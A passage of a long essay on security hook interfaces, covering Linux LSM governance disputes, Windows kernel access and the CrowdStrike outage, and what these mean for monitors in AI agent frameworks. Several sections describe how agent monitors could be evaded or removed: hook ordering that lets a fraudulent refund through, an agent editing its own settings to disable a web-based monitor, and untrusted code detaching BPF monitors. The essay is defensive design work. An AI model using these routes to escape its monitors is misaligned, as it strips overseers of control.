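Torvalds had asked for LSM's indirection in 2001 but later came to doubt stacking. After researchers published another processor flaw involving indirect calls, Torvalds (2024), in *Hardcoded security module suggestion*, complained about the overhead of the indirect calls the kernel used to reach its modules. He wanted a single module built into the kernel. Cook replied that people had needed small modules alongside a large one for a decade, and Moore refused to merge a change that replaced everything with a single-module design. That August, developers replaced the indirect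 calls with static ones and kept stacking.

Linux in late 2026 can run many small modules together, but standard kernels are still designed for at most one large one. A July 2026 documentation change, Wallace's *[PATCH 2/2] doc*, still refers to "the one 'major' module". Schaufler (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 00/15] LSM*, proposed removing the restriction after testing SELinux, Smack and AppArmor on two Linux distributions. One combination required a change to systemd. Even full stacking would not settle conflicts between policies, since Schaufler's 2023 patches did not guarantee that one module's enforcement wouldn't interfere with another's behavior.

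A new standard for agents can avoid two of these problems from the start. It can give each monitor its own space for labels on messages, notes and tasks. It can also require the framework to report to each monitor, when it registers, which of its requested hooks it will get. If the fraud monitor can't get the refund hook, it should not start.

### One refund, two monitors

Conflicts between monitors are harder to avoid. Suppose a fraudster e-mails the shop about somebody else's lamp and asks for a refund to a new bank account. The agent requests the refund and adds the note "Requested by eve@example.net", which the payment provider will store.

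The fraud monitor compares any e-mail address in the note with the one in the order record and denies the refund if they differ. It allows refunds whose notes contain no address, because most notes don't have one. The redaction monitor replaces e-mail addresses in notes with "REDACTED", because the provider doesn't need them.

| Order | Note that the fraud monitor receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
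| Fraud monitor first | Requested by eve@example.net | Refund denied |
| Redaction monitor first | Requested by REDACTED | Refund paid to the fraudster |
| Both at once, on the original call | Requested by eve@example.net | Refund denied |

Always running the fraud monitor first would be risky, because the redaction monitor can still change a call after the fraud monitor approves it. If a fault in the redaction monitor turned 60 euros into 600, the fraud monitor would not check the new amount.

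A better rule would be to first run the monitors that modify calls, then send the deciding monitors both the original and the final arguments. The fraud monitor could find the suspicious address in the original and check the amount in the final version. If anything changed the call after that, the deciding monitors would have to run again.

This rule requires the shop to share the customer's address with the fraud monitor. If another company runs that monitor and the shop's privacy policy forbids sharing addresses with it, the two policies conflict in whatever order the monitors run. The redaction monitor could compare the addresses itself and replace the address with "differs from the order record", but then the two vendors would have to cooperate. An interface can expose such a conflict, but the shop has to decide which policy matters more.

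### The rules in current frameworks

Agent frameworks already have different rules for several monitors.

| System | Order | When monitors disagree | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | All at once | The strictest verdict wins | They run the configured hooks |
| Azure SRE Agent | Microsoft's hooks, then the agent's, then the customer's hooks for the whole installation | The first hard denial or "ask" ends the check | They inherit installation-wide tool hooks but not the parent's own |
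| Microsoft's adapter contract | The order in which the developer added them | The first denial ends the check | It depends on the framework; in CrewAI, hooks cover every crew (group of agents) in the process |

In the Azure agent, if the fraud monitor returns "ask" to have an employee confirm a refund, the framework skips all the remaining hooks, including any that would have denied the refund. Microsoft warns customers not to rely on an installation-wide hook as a "final backstop", since it runs last and an earlier hook can prevent it from running.

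A denial in the Azure agent isn't always final either. A hard denial is final, but a soft rejection blocks the call only if no later hook returns "ask". If one does, the framework discards the rejection and the user can approve the call. Hooks that use a language model to decide can return only soft rejections. For a fraud monitor, the difference matters enough that a standard should name the two verdicts separately.

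A sub-agent in the Azure product can't stop to ask the user, so an "ask" before a tool call blocks the call. An "ask" after the call withholds the result and tells the sub-agent to try another approach. So a monitor that asks about every refund would work as intended in the shop's first agent but block all refunds in the second.

Running hooks at the same time, as Claude Code does, ensures that one monitor's verdict doesn't prevent another from receiving the call, but it also means no monitor can check another's changes. According to Anthropic, a hook that filters only for the Bash tool can deny a shell command from the Monitor tool, but Claude Code ignores any rewritten version the hook returns. If such a hook removed a customer's address from the command, the original would still run.

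Microsoft's adapter contract has a similar weakness, at least on paper. A single check can return changed arguments, but when several checks run in a chain, the contract has the adapter pass the same request to each and return a plain approval if they all allow it. Taken literally, this means neither the next monitor nor the tool would receive a redacted note. An actual adapter may handle this better, but the contract should specify how.

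Stopping at the first denial saves time but can leave monitors with wrong records. Suppose one monitor limits the agent to ten refunds a day and counts each one it allows. If a later monitor denies three of them, the count is three too high. The message proposed earlier for reporting every attempted call would fix this if it also gave each monitor the final outcome.

### Protecting a monitor from removal

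These rules work only while the monitors stay attached. LSM's original design let a module unregister itself, which returned the kernel to its default policy. Smalley and colleagues explain that the current framework has no mechanism for removing registered hooks. Developers have also deprecated SELinux's method of removing itself. Administrators choose the modules when they build or start the kernel, so changing them usually requires restarting the computer.

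BPF LSM is more flexible. Since 2020, it has let administrators load small access-control programs into a running kernel through eBPF, which *ContractWarden* also uses. Each program attaches to an LSM hook. The example in the kernel's documentation runs when a process asks to change the access rights on part of its memory. If that part lies in the heap, an area for data that a process creates as it runs, the program returns an error and the kernel refuses the request.

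BPF programs attached to the same hook can also conflict. A correction by arielsilver77, *[PATCH v2] docs/bpf*, points out that the kernel stops running them as soon as one returns an error. The documentation had suggested that every program always runs and receives the previous program's answer, so someone who relied on it to log every request would have missed those that an earlier program refused.

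The larger problem is that a BPF program can be removed, as well as loaded, without a restart. It normally stays attached only while something holds a reference to it. Administrators can keep it in place by "pinning" it, which stores a reference in a special file system, but a process with enough privileges can delete that reference.

An attacker may not need to remove the program to disable it. Many BPF programs keep their settings in tables called maps. Meta, for example, uses BPF LSM to protect the machines that process private WhatsApp data, and a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (October 2026) describes programs controlled entirely by such maps. If an attacker could change the entries, the programs would stay attached but might no longer protect anything.

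Christian Brauner raised both problems at a Linux developers' summit in 2026 while speaking about systemd, one of the projects that want to use BPF LSM. According to *Securing BPF LSMs against tampering*, a summary of the talk posted by LinuxBot, he wants a way to stop anyone from removing BPF LSM programs or tampering with their private data. Without that guarantee, BPF LSM doesn't fully meet Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be tamperproof.

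Controlling which programs the kernel accepts is a related problem. Roberts (2026), in *[PATCH] Add LoadPin support for eBPF program loking*, proposes blocking BPF programs from untrusted file systems as an alternative to the signatures that kernel developers had long debated. This could stop an attacker from loading a hostile program, but it wouldn't by itself protect programs already loaded.

Meta also uses BPF LSM to confine untrusted code that runs during AI training and when models respond to prompts, blocking access to the network and files, among other things, according to *BpfJailer* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025). If this code could detach the monitor, it would no longer need to find a way around the rules.

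### Who may install or disable a monitor

On an agent platform, the user, the organization's administrator, the vendor and the agent itself might all try to change the monitors. In the Azure agent, only administrators can configure hooks, and customers can't disable Microsoft's own safety hooks. Microsoft advises giving the right to configure hooks only to trusted people, since a hook's explicit "allow" can override the product's access rules.

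Claude Code gives users more freedom. They can add hooks in their own settings, in a project's settings or through plugins. An administrator can add "managed" hooks, which stay on when a user disables all the others. The administrator can also block everyone else's hooks, which prevents a malicious plugin from adding one but also disables a safety monitor that a user has installed.

A user's monitor can also stop running without anyone disabling it. Claude Code's cloud sessions don't read the settings file on the user's computer, so they don't run the hooks in that file. If an employee of the shop tested a refund monitor on a laptop and then moved the work to the cloud, refunds would go unchecked unless the monitor's hook was also in the project's or the administrator's settings.

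Even managed hooks may have a weak point. Claude Code can restrict hooks that call a web address, including managed ones, to an approved list. The restriction takes effect if anyone defines a list at any level of the settings, and Claude Code merges the lists from all levels. Read literally, these rules mean a user could disable the shop's web-based monitor by defining a list that omits its address, unless the administrator had already listed it. An agent that can write to its own settings files, like those Li and colleagues tested, might be able to do the same.

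Monitors that run inside the agent's own process are even easier to remove. Microsoft's adapter for CrewAI has an `unregister()` function that deactivates its hooks. Developers need such a function for testing, but a malicious plugin in the same process could presumably call it too.

A standard could divide the rights as follows:

| Party | Install | Update | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Monitors that add restrictions to the user's own sessions | Their own monitors | Their own monitors |
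| Administrator | Monitors for the whole organization | Those monitors, after checking who published the new version | Any monitor except the vendor's |
| Vendor | Safety checks for its own product | Its own checks, with notice to customers | Its own checks, with notice to customers |
| Agent | None | None | None |

Hook updates need as much care as installation because they are a supply-chain risk. A compromised publisher could put hostile code into a monitor that the shop already trusts. The framework should therefore record each monitor's exact version and keep it fixed for the whole session, as Microsoft's adapter contract does with policies.

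The requirement in the last row is the hardest to enforce on a personal computer, where the user is also the administrator and the agent often runs with the user's permissions. The agent can probably change any setting the user can. To prevent this, the monitor's files and settings would have to belong to a separate account, or each change to them would need approval on another device, as Maloyan and Namiot require for risky actions.

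The administrator must be able to remove a monitor. If monitors were impossible to remove, a faulty one that fails closed could stop the shop from paying any refunds, and malicious software could use the same protection to make itself permanent. The removal method should be one the agent can't use, such as restarting the framework with new settings from a protected account. The framework should also report each removal to a log outside the agent's reach, so that a missing monitor isn't mistaken for one that has found nothing wrong.

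## Who decided which hooks Linux has

Until 2007 a company could write its own security module for Linux, and customers could load it into a running kernel without anyone else's approval. That year a change by James Morris, a kernel security developer, required security modules to be built into the kernel. A company that didn't build its own kernel could then use only the modules its distributor had included. Each part of the official kernel has maintainers who decide which changes enter it, and Torvalds has the final say.

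### The end of loadable modules

In *security*, the note accompanying the change, Morris argued that nobody could unload a security module safely and that no module in the official kernel source needed to be unloaded. Only outside modules used the feature, and Morris described these as often binary-only (distributed without source code), illegal and dangerous, citing modules that silently took over SELinux's hooks.

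Thomas Fricaccia complained on the kernel's mailing list that customers would now be locked into whatever security system their distributor provided. He argued in part that Sarbanes-Oxley, an American law on company accounts, required businesses to run standard kernels. Alan Cox, a kernel developer, replied that the law didn't cover which kernels businesses run.

Cowan, who had helped design LSM, made a better case. He said that many companies have their own rules about which kernels employees may run, and that anyone uncomfortable compiling a kernel could never try a module their distributor didn't ship. His own project, AppArmor, would not be harmed, because three distributions already shipped it, but business users would find it harder to get newer modules such as TOMOYO. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel developer, answered that customers who loaded an outside module lost their distributor's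 support anyway, so they might as well build their own kernel. Avi Kivity pointed out that they would then also lose the distributor's testing.

Torvalds had accepted Morris's change but wasn't firmly committed to it. He wrote that he was "perfectly willing to unapply it" if people had real uses for outside modules, and that he didn't think LSM needed to be "controlled". Two days later he complained that nobody had come forward with such a use and declared the matter closed until someone did.

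Jan Engelhardt soon described MultiAdmin, a module that could, for example, let professors manage their students' accounts without full control of the computer. According to Edge (2007), in *LSM*, Morris agreed that this seemed to be a real use, although it wasn't clear that MultiAdmin needed to be loadable. Another developer proposed a compromise that would let whoever built the kernel choose either arrangement, but Linux kept the closed version.

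In 2024, Tetsuo Handa, who develops TOMOYO, proposed allowing loadable security modules again. He argued that more people could then use modules that met their needs. Moore replied that changes that complicate LSM without benefiting the kernel or the modules already in it were not good candidates for acceptance.

Handa then got a TOMOYO-only version into the kernel. Torvalds (2024), in *[GIT PULL] tomoyo update for v6.12*, said he had treated it as a routine update because it changed only TOMOYO's own files. Other developers objected that a module managing its own hook registrations would set a bad precedent, and Moore reversed the change that October in *tomoyo*.

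### SELinux, AppArmor and Smack

The 2007 decision ended loadable modules, but in the same month Torvalds defended LSM against developers who would have been content with a single security system. SELinux, which bases decisions on labels attached to files and processes, was then the only major module in the official kernel. AppArmor uses path names instead, and Smack uses a simpler system of labels. Morris warned that accepting Smack would commit Linux to LSM, which the developers could still remove while SELinux was its only user. Torvalds refused to consider removing it, because the point of LSM had been to escape the attitude that "only my version is correct".

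Smalley, who worked on SELinux at the NSA, argued for fewer modules. He asked why Torvalds wanted interchangeable security modules after rejecting interchangeable schedulers, the kernel components that decide which program runs next. Linux supports many file systems, but they all have to offer programs the same basic operations. Security modules differ far more, and Smalley predicted "chaos for application developers and users" if the kernel accepted many of them. Smack also seemed to do nothing that SELinux couldn't do with small extensions.

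Torvalds answered that developers can measure which scheduler performs better, while security experts were still arguing over whether to use labels or path names, even though a system could use both. He wanted to merge Smack and AppArmor mainly to end the claim that SELinux was sufficient for everyone. In a longer message, he conceded much of Smalley's point, saying that interchangeable parts are usually bad because they split developers between separate programs, and that he would have much preferred one security system that everyone accepted. He had pushed for LSM because the arguments were preventing anyone from getting work done.

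Cox's reason was that something much better than SELinux would eventually appear, and Linux would need LSM to switch to it. In the meantime, the interface let researchers try out new ideas.

All three modules are now in the kernel. The quarrel suggests that a neutral interface may need protection from the developers of whichever module arrived first. Torvalds could provide that protection because he had authority over all the developers and no module of his own.

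### The written rules

For years the formal requirement for a new module was light. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Development*, the kernel would accept a module once its developers had documented what it was meant to protect against and when people would use it. Moore (2023), in *ANN*, announced a longer set of rules after several rounds of comments from other developers. The Linux kernel's *Linux Security Module Subsystem* document contains a slightly revised version. A new module must meet these conditions, among others:

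- Its developers commit to maintaining it for a long time, even if they change jobs, or provide a succession plan.
- Its security model or the experience of using it differs enough from existing modules to justify the extra work.
- Its documentation describes the threats it addresses, and the LSM community considers both the threats and the protection reasonable.
- It comes with public tests and any tools needed to run it.
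- Its developers can support every interface it offers to users for at least 20 years.

A new hook must have documentation and be general enough for other modules to use. At least one module in the official kernel, other than BPF LSM, must also make meaningful use of it. Under the rules, BPF LSM is a "pass through" because it has no policy of its own and only hands each request to whatever program an administrator has loaded. Its use of a hook wouldn't show what the hook was for or what a sensible check would look like.

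These rules are more useful to an outsider than the old ones, but meeting them doesn't guarantee acceptance. The document says they are incomplete and leaves the final decision to the maintainers and reviewers. Some reviewers develop existing modules, so they help decide whether a possible rival is different enough.

### A hook for firmware commands

In March 2026 developers at Nvidia ran into the rule about hooks when they wanted to check the commands that programs send to a device's firmware, the software that runs inside the device. Romanovsky (2026), in *[PATCH 0/3] Firmware LSM hook*, explained why the existing hooks weren't enough. Programs send these commands through `ioctl`, a general system call for controlling devices. LSM has a hook there, but it doesn't receive the details of the command, because the device's driver copies them from the program's memory only later. The new hook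 would run after the driver assembled the final command and just before the driver sent it to the device.

The hook's position fits LSM's principles, since a module would check exactly what the device was about to receive. But in the patches, neither SELinux nor any other module in the kernel used the hook. Nvidia expected administrators to write BPF programs for it, while Moore asked for a proper implementation in an existing module.

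Romanovsky replied that the format of the commands varied between manufacturers and sometimes between versions of the same firmware, so a general module could do little with them. Moore suggested having the firmware request a permission check from the kernel before doing anything sensitive, since it could already interpret its own commands. Romanovsky objected that this would add a call for every command and that manufacturers would never describe their special features in a common format. Moore thought the extra calls could be avoided but had no answer to the second problem. He invited Nvidia to add support to any existing module, after which the developers could reconsider the hook.

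Nvidia tried another route three weeks later. Romanovsky (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/4] Firmware LSM hook*, presented a hook for BPF programs only. Moore objected that it used parts of LSM's machinery without creating a hook that other modules could use. He offered to help with a full LSM hook and said Nvidia could otherwise build a BPF hook entirely outside LSM. In late April the developers were still discussing whether the commands were stable enough to check. Jason Gunthorpe promised to remove any device from `fwctl`, a kernel interface for firmware commands, if its maker didn't keep its command format stable.

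The rule helped here by exposing a problem with Nvidia's hook that every administrator would have faced. It is hard to write policies for a hook that delivers a block of bytes in an unknown format. But the rule also excluded the people who wanted the hook. The equivalent at the online shop would be if the framework's developers refused to add a hook for a fraud monitor until one of their own monitors used it.

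### TSEM: three years without a decision

TSEM (Trusted Security Event Modeling) is a framework for modeling how a system should behave, including with machine learning. Wettstein (2023) submitted it in February of that year, and the kernel's patch tracker lists part of the submission as "Changes Requested". Almost three years later, Wettstein was still waiting for a decision.

Dr. Greg (2025), in *A formal request for process clarifications*, complained that TSEM had received no substantive review in all that time. Schaufler had criticized how the code was divided into patches, saying that a reviewer should be able to follow how each part is used. Wettstein wanted written instructions for dividing a large new module, and said that Moore, who would ultimately decide, had declined to give any. The developers were prepared to take the matter to the Technical Advisory Board, which Wettstein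 treated as an appeals body.

In January 2026 the argument continued under the title *Improved guidance for LSM submissions*. Moore pointed to the kernel's general advice on patches and had no time to write anything more specific. Schaufler added that reviewers had given the necessary advice in 2023, that they were not a chartered organization, and that many were overworked or did the work as a hobby. Wettstein suggested that Microsoft, which employs Moore, provide more resources. Moore replied that the shortage was of personal time and energy, and that other work would benefit more people. Moore also described resisting employers, and leaving some, when their wishes conflicted with the kernel's interests.

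The complaint that there was no substantive review seems exaggerated. In January 2024 Moore replied in detail to patches that Wettstein had posted the previous July. In February 2025 Moore explained that he wouldn't accept modules that enforce a policy asynchronously, without making the operation wait for a verdict. That objection is reasonable, given how much damage AgentSentinel's late reactions allowed. But six months is a long wait for a review, and after nearly three years the developers had neither an acceptance nor a clear refusal. A refusal with reasons would have let them decide whether to redesign TSEM or give up.

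In *A formal request for process clarifications*, Torvalds (2025) declined to intervene, saying that if Wettstein couldn't convince the LSM developers, he couldn't convince Torvalds either. Torvalds now thought Linux had too many security modules and had gone from diversity to confusion "years ago". He advised developers to standardize on existing security models.

Smalley had made a similar argument in 2007. Dr. Greg replied that TSEM was meant to address this problem, since it was general infrastructure and not another fixed policy. He warned that without an "open playing field", Linux would split according to corporate interests, as commercial versions of Unix had.

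### Signed BPF programs and Hornet

The other long dispute was about signing BPF programs. A company may want its kernels to load only programs it has approved and digitally signed. But the kernel has to adapt many BPF programs to its own version, so the program it runs differs from the file on disk and no longer matches the signature.

KP Singh's solution, which Linux adopted in version 6.18, is to sign a small loader program that needs no adaptation. The loader contains a hash, or fingerprint, of the real program and its starting data. Before loading them, it checks both against the hash and stops if they don't match. *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected* (Alden, 2025) describes the argument that followed.

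The LSM hook for loading programs runs after the kernel has verified the loader's signature but before the loader has checked the real program, so a security module could record a successful load that later fails. Blaise Boscaccy proposed that the kernel check all the parts itself and then call the hook. Moore and James Bottomley supported this. Bottomley argued that a module should be able to rely on all integrity checks being complete when its hook runs.

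Singh asked which security policy required the change, since a module could already refuse any unsigned program. Moore had no single case in mind but wanted administrators to be free to write their own policies. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, compared the loader to a self-extracting archive. If the signature covers the whole archive, including the code that unpacks it, the unpacked files don't need their own signatures. Starovoitov rejected the change in October 2025 and asked Moore to stop pushing for it.

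Supporters of the fuller check also had the option of Hornet, a security module that verifies both the loader and the data it carries. Moore said that it uses only existing LSM hooks, changes no code inside BPF and works alongside Singh's signatures, and that administrators can turn it off. Moore's main argument concerned loaders that other companies supply without source code. An administrator who relies on such a loader to check its own data has to establish that it does so, whereas with Hornet the kernel would check the data directly.

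Starovoitov objected to Hornet too. Moore still added it to `linux-next`, the collection of changes that developers test before the next release, and planned to explain the disagreement when he asked Torvalds to accept it. In June 2026 Torvalds ordered its removal and said he would never accept Hornet. He said LSM developers could not override "the people who actually write the real code", and that security was "the subservient party" in the relationship.

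Torvalds then explained that decision in a thread called *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*. He sometimes overrides maintainers, but only after someone has convinced him that they are being unreasonable. He admitted that he held LSM developers to a higher standard because they had disagreed with each other for over two decades, and that this might not be entirely fair. Moore asked why an objection from BPF developers should block code entirely within the security part of the kernel. Torvalds replied that he wasn't competent to choose between the two designs and had to rely on maintainers' opinions. Three BPF maintainers had objected, their reasons made more sense to him, and he had seen no sign that Hornet's supporters had tried the alternative those maintainers offered.

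Moore admitted that Hornet calls one BPF function to get the fingerprint of a program's data, which BPF's developers considered an intrusion into their internals. He thought this objection was weak because networking code used the same group of functions much more heavily. He also pointed to several earlier attempts at compromise and concluded that Torvalds had identified no specific failing in Hornet, only a disagreement between two groups.

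Torvalds's technical argument was that a security module has no need to check whether a signature passed, because a program with an invalid signature won't load. This applies to the loader's signature, but it doesn't help an administrator who wants to know whether an unfamiliar loader checks its data. Serge Hallyn recalled that problem as one of the main objections to the BPF design.

But the BPF developers had made some progress on that problem. Bottomley noted that a newer set of their patches, not yet in the kernel, has the loader call a specific kernel function to check the data. Someone could run the loader in a sandbox and see whether it made the call. Hornet's method would still be easier, but Bottomley thought the task had gone from "pretty impossible to doable".

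BPF's maintainers had a legitimate interest in the outcome, because if Hornet depended on their internal functions, it could make those functions harder to change. But the maintainers of the code Hornet inspected had enough influence to keep it out even though it added no hooks. If agent frameworks worked this way, the developers of the shop's refund tool could block a fraud monitor because they disliked how it examined refunds, even if the monitor used only standard hooks.

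### What outside vendors can use

Companies that sell security software have a weaker position than any of these developers, because they usually want to ship products on their own schedule. Chernykh (2025), in *An opinion about Linux security*, develops endpoint detection and response software, which looks for attacks on a company's computers and tries to stop them. He named three routes for such products, all with problems:

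- eBPF is now the main option, but the kernel restricts what its programs can do, including how they use loops, and older kernels lack some of the necessary support.
- `fanotify`, a kernel interface created with antivirus products in mind, doesn't let a vendor protect its own software from tampering. Chernykh (2024), in *Yet another vision of Linux security*, adds that it covers only the file system, while current products also control processes and network traffic.
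- Loadable kernel code can work around the missing interfaces, but it can make the system less stable and less secure.

Chernykh also complained that outside modules could no longer use LSM. Schaufler replied that Linux had never had an LSM interface for them. Morris's 2007 note seems to contradict this, since it describes outside modules using such an interface, but Schaufler may have meant that the developers never promised to support it. He defended eBPF's restrictions as the only protection against malicious or badly written programs and asked for concrete proposals, preferably with code.

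Chernykh had built a prototype of a new interface for security vendors and published it online. Smalley (2025), in *An opinion about Linux security*, asked whether Chernykh had ever posted the patches to the mailing list, since a link to a website was not a request for review. Smalley also suggested that Chernykh try to build the product with eBPF and report any specific shortcomings to the developers.

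Any vendor can propose an interface, but getting one accepted requires knowledge of the community's customs, long-term commitment and reviewers who have time. Even Nvidia, whose developers already contribute to the kernel, struggled to get one accepted.

### Did control keep the interface coherent?

Maintainers can reasonably argue that LSM works well because they kept control of it. When they replaced the single table of hooks with lists in 2015, and indirect calls with static ones in 2024, they could update every official module at the same time. Binary-only modules from dozens of companies would have made this much harder, since each change might have broken a product that customers depended on. The kernel's rules explicitly exclude LSM hooks from its promise of stable interfaces, so maintainers can still make such changes.

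This approach has still had problems. The PeX researchers learned that at least one hook had an undocumented restriction, and running two large modules together still causes trouble. Torvalds, who had insisted on several modules in 2007, was complaining by 2025 that there were too many.

BPF LSM is a partial test of whether LSM could have stayed coherent with less control. Administrators can attach their own programs without anyone reviewing the policy, which is much of what Cowan and Fricaccia wanted, but the maintainers still decide which hooks exist. The maintainers have still been able to rework LSM, as they did in 2024 when they switched it to static calls. This suggests that keeping the hooks coherent requires control over the hooks but much less control over who may use them. The evidence is limited because LSM was already 17 years old when BPF LSM arrived, and a new interface might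 need closer supervision while its hooks are still changing.

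## How Microsoft and Apple set the terms for security vendors

Microsoft alone decides which hooks Windows offers, and Apple does the same for macOS, whereas Linux has no single owner and its maintainers argue about hooks in public. Microsoft also makes Defender, which competes directly with products from vendors such as CrowdStrike and Sophos, and Apple includes the XProtect malware scanner with every Mac. An outside vendor therefore needs hooks from a company that might prefer customers to use its own protection.

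### PatchGuard and the quarrel over Vista

Antivirus companies used to hook into Windows by altering its kernel while it ran. Many changed the system service table, which maps each system call to the function that handles it, so that every call reached the antivirus product first. Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, notes that Microsoft never officially supported this but did nothing to prevent it. Malware used the same technique to hide.

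Starting in 2005, Kernel Patch Protection, usually called PatchGuard, ended the practice of patching the kernel in 64-bit versions of Windows. It periodically checks the kernel's code and main tables and halts the computer if something has changed them. According to a commentary in eWeek, Microsoft exempted the 32-bit versions largely out of consideration for vendors that relied on patching.

The quarrel became public in 2006, shortly before the release of Windows Vista. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reports that McAfee bought a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times to accuse Microsoft of shutting security companies out. In an open letter, McAfee's chief executive argued that independent companies had been the most reliable defenders of Windows, and that if Microsoft controlled both the system and its protection, one failure would affect 97% of the world's desktops.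 McAfee also objected that customers couldn't turn off the Windows Security Center, Microsoft's security panel, even after buying a rival product.

The eWeek commentator called the letter dishonest because it implied that PatchGuard affected every version of Vista. Symantec was more careful, and its spokesperson said the company didn't want Microsoft to remove PatchGuard, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006). The spokesperson also denied that Symantec had formally complained to the European Commission, saying it had only answered the Commission's questions. Stratechery later wrote that Symantec had filed a complaint about kernel access, but the 2006 denial is probably better evidence.

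Symantec argued mainly that PatchGuard hindered innovation. One of its vice presidents told eWeek that it put outside companies at a disadvantage in developing new products, although hackers had already got past it. On this view, PatchGuard restricted law-abiding companies more than criminals. Yet *Windows Vista Kernel Mode Security*, by Symantec's own researcher Conover, found that Vista's new kernel protections, including PatchGuard, dramatically reduced the opportunities for attack, despite some weaknesses. That finding is fairly credible because it didn't help Symantec.

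In October 2006 Microsoft partly gave way, promising vendors a supported way to monitor the 64-bit kernel and letting them switch off parts of the Security Center. McAfee soon complained that Microsoft hadn't delivered the kernel access, as CDRinfo reported. PatchGuard stayed, and in 2008 Vista's first service pack added documented kernel functions for security products. A vendor's driver could use these to register with Windows for a notification whenever a program was about to start, and block it. Vendors could no longer put hooks wherever they liked, but their drivers still ran inside the kernel.

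### What Microsoft promised in 2009

On 16 December 2009, the European Commission published concessions that Microsoft had made in two competition cases. The undertaking on interoperability mostly concerns office documents, e-mail and servers, but in one paragraph Microsoft (2009) promises to document the Windows programming interfaces that its own security products use and to make them available to other companies' security products. If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft must instead license it to vendors royalty-free and on fair terms.

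The undertaking covers Microsoft Security Essentials, Forefront Endpoint Protection 2010 and their successors, which presumably include today's Defender. It does not mention the kernel. Other vendors can demand access to the interfaces that Microsoft's own security products use. As long as Defender relies on functions that only a kernel driver can call, rivals must be able to call them too. But if Microsoft moved Defender to an interface outside the kernel and opened that interface to everyone, nothing in the relevant paragraph of the undertaking seems to prevent it from closing the kernel to all security products.

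After the CrowdStrike failure in July 2024, a Microsoft spokesman read the paragraph more broadly. He told the Wall Street Journal that Microsoft could not legally wall off Windows as Apple had done with its system, because it had agreed to give security companies the same access that it had itself. He summarized the promise of equal access fairly, but that promise didn't require Microsoft to keep the kernel open, since it could also have made access equal by moving its own product out of the kernel.

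The Commission rejected the accusation. *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage* (Armangau, 2024) quotes its spokesperson as saying that Microsoft was free to adapt its security "in line with EU competition law" and had never raised security concerns about the matter. The undertaking also let Microsoft withdraw after ten years, with a year's notice, so Microsoft could have ended it as early as December 2019.

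Microsoft still had some reason for caution. A dominant company that shuts its rivals out of the kernel might face a new competition case regardless of its 2009 undertaking, and the Commission didn't specify in its reply which changes it would accept. Internet Governance Project's *Mandated interoperability cybersecurity the fateful tradeoff underlying the CrowdStrike incident* (2024) describes mandated interoperability as a trade-off between security and easier market entry. That seems a fairer description of the undertaking than either side gave in 2024.

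### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a kernel driver. CrowdStrike also sends out files of detection rules, which an interpreter inside Falcon compares with activity on the computer. Because the files are data, CrowdStrike can change the rules without releasing a new driver, which helps Falcon recognize new attacks quickly.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed Windows:

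1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of rule for attacks that misuse named pipes and similar channels between programs. The definition listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the last input. The first rules sent to customers did the same, so the interpreter never needed the missing value.
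3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did need it. The program that validates new rules approved this one because it also assumed 21 inputs.
4. The interpreter tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and because this happened in the kernel, Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But the driver loads early in startup to catch malware that also starts early, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights, shops couldn't take card payments and hospitals cancelled operations. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online.

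Microsoft's certification program couldn't have caught the fault, because CrowdStrike submits each new version of Falcon for Microsoft's tests with the rule files current at the time, and the faulty file came months later. CrowdStrike also sent the file to all customers at once. A staged release would have prevented most of the damage, even with the driver still in the kernel. The company has since added staged releases, a check on the number of inputs, and controls that let customers choose when to receive new rules.

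Security products should be moved out of the kernel because CrowdStrike's mistake, made in an ordinary program, would normally have crashed only that program. This is a better argument than Stratechery's, which is that Macs and Linux computers escaped because both systems had locked outside software out of the kernel. Companies can still load their own kernel code on Linux, and the Macs' escape isn't good evidence because CrowdStrike sent the faulty file only to Windows machines.

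### Microsoft's alternative to kernel drivers

Microsoft met security vendors in September 2024 and announced that it would build ways for their products to work outside the kernel. A private preview for selected partners was due to begin in July 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. The resulting Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

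Microsoft's *What's next* describes a design in which the vendor's product runs as an ordinary program, while Microsoft's code handles the parts that have to touch the kernel. The product can receive and block events involving files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks the kernel's internal objects. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms meant to get the computer running again.

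The vendors' plans show how early this is:

| Product | Planned use of the platform |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender Antivirus Free | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft Defender | First quarter of 2027, in preview |
| ESET Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| SentinelOne Singularity, Trellix EDRF, TrendAI Vision One | First half of 2027 |

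Vendors can use the platform and keep their kernel drivers. In CRN's *Microsoft Says It Is ‘Committed To Ensuring A Level Playing Field’*, Microsoft promised that kernel access would remain available to vendors that need it. Bitdefender welcomed the platform as an alternative foundation outside the kernel, but CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu described it as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have. In 2024, CrowdStrike wrote that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could work without any kernel driver.

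Sophos' *Endpoint security ecosystem* lists five kernel drivers in the company's Windows product. Two intercept file and process activity, which Microsoft's new platform covers at least in part. Two more intercept network traffic, which isn't among the areas Microsoft names for the first release. The fifth loads early at startup. When Sophos wrote the article, Windows required a vendor to supply such a driver to register as an antivirus product and turn Defender off.

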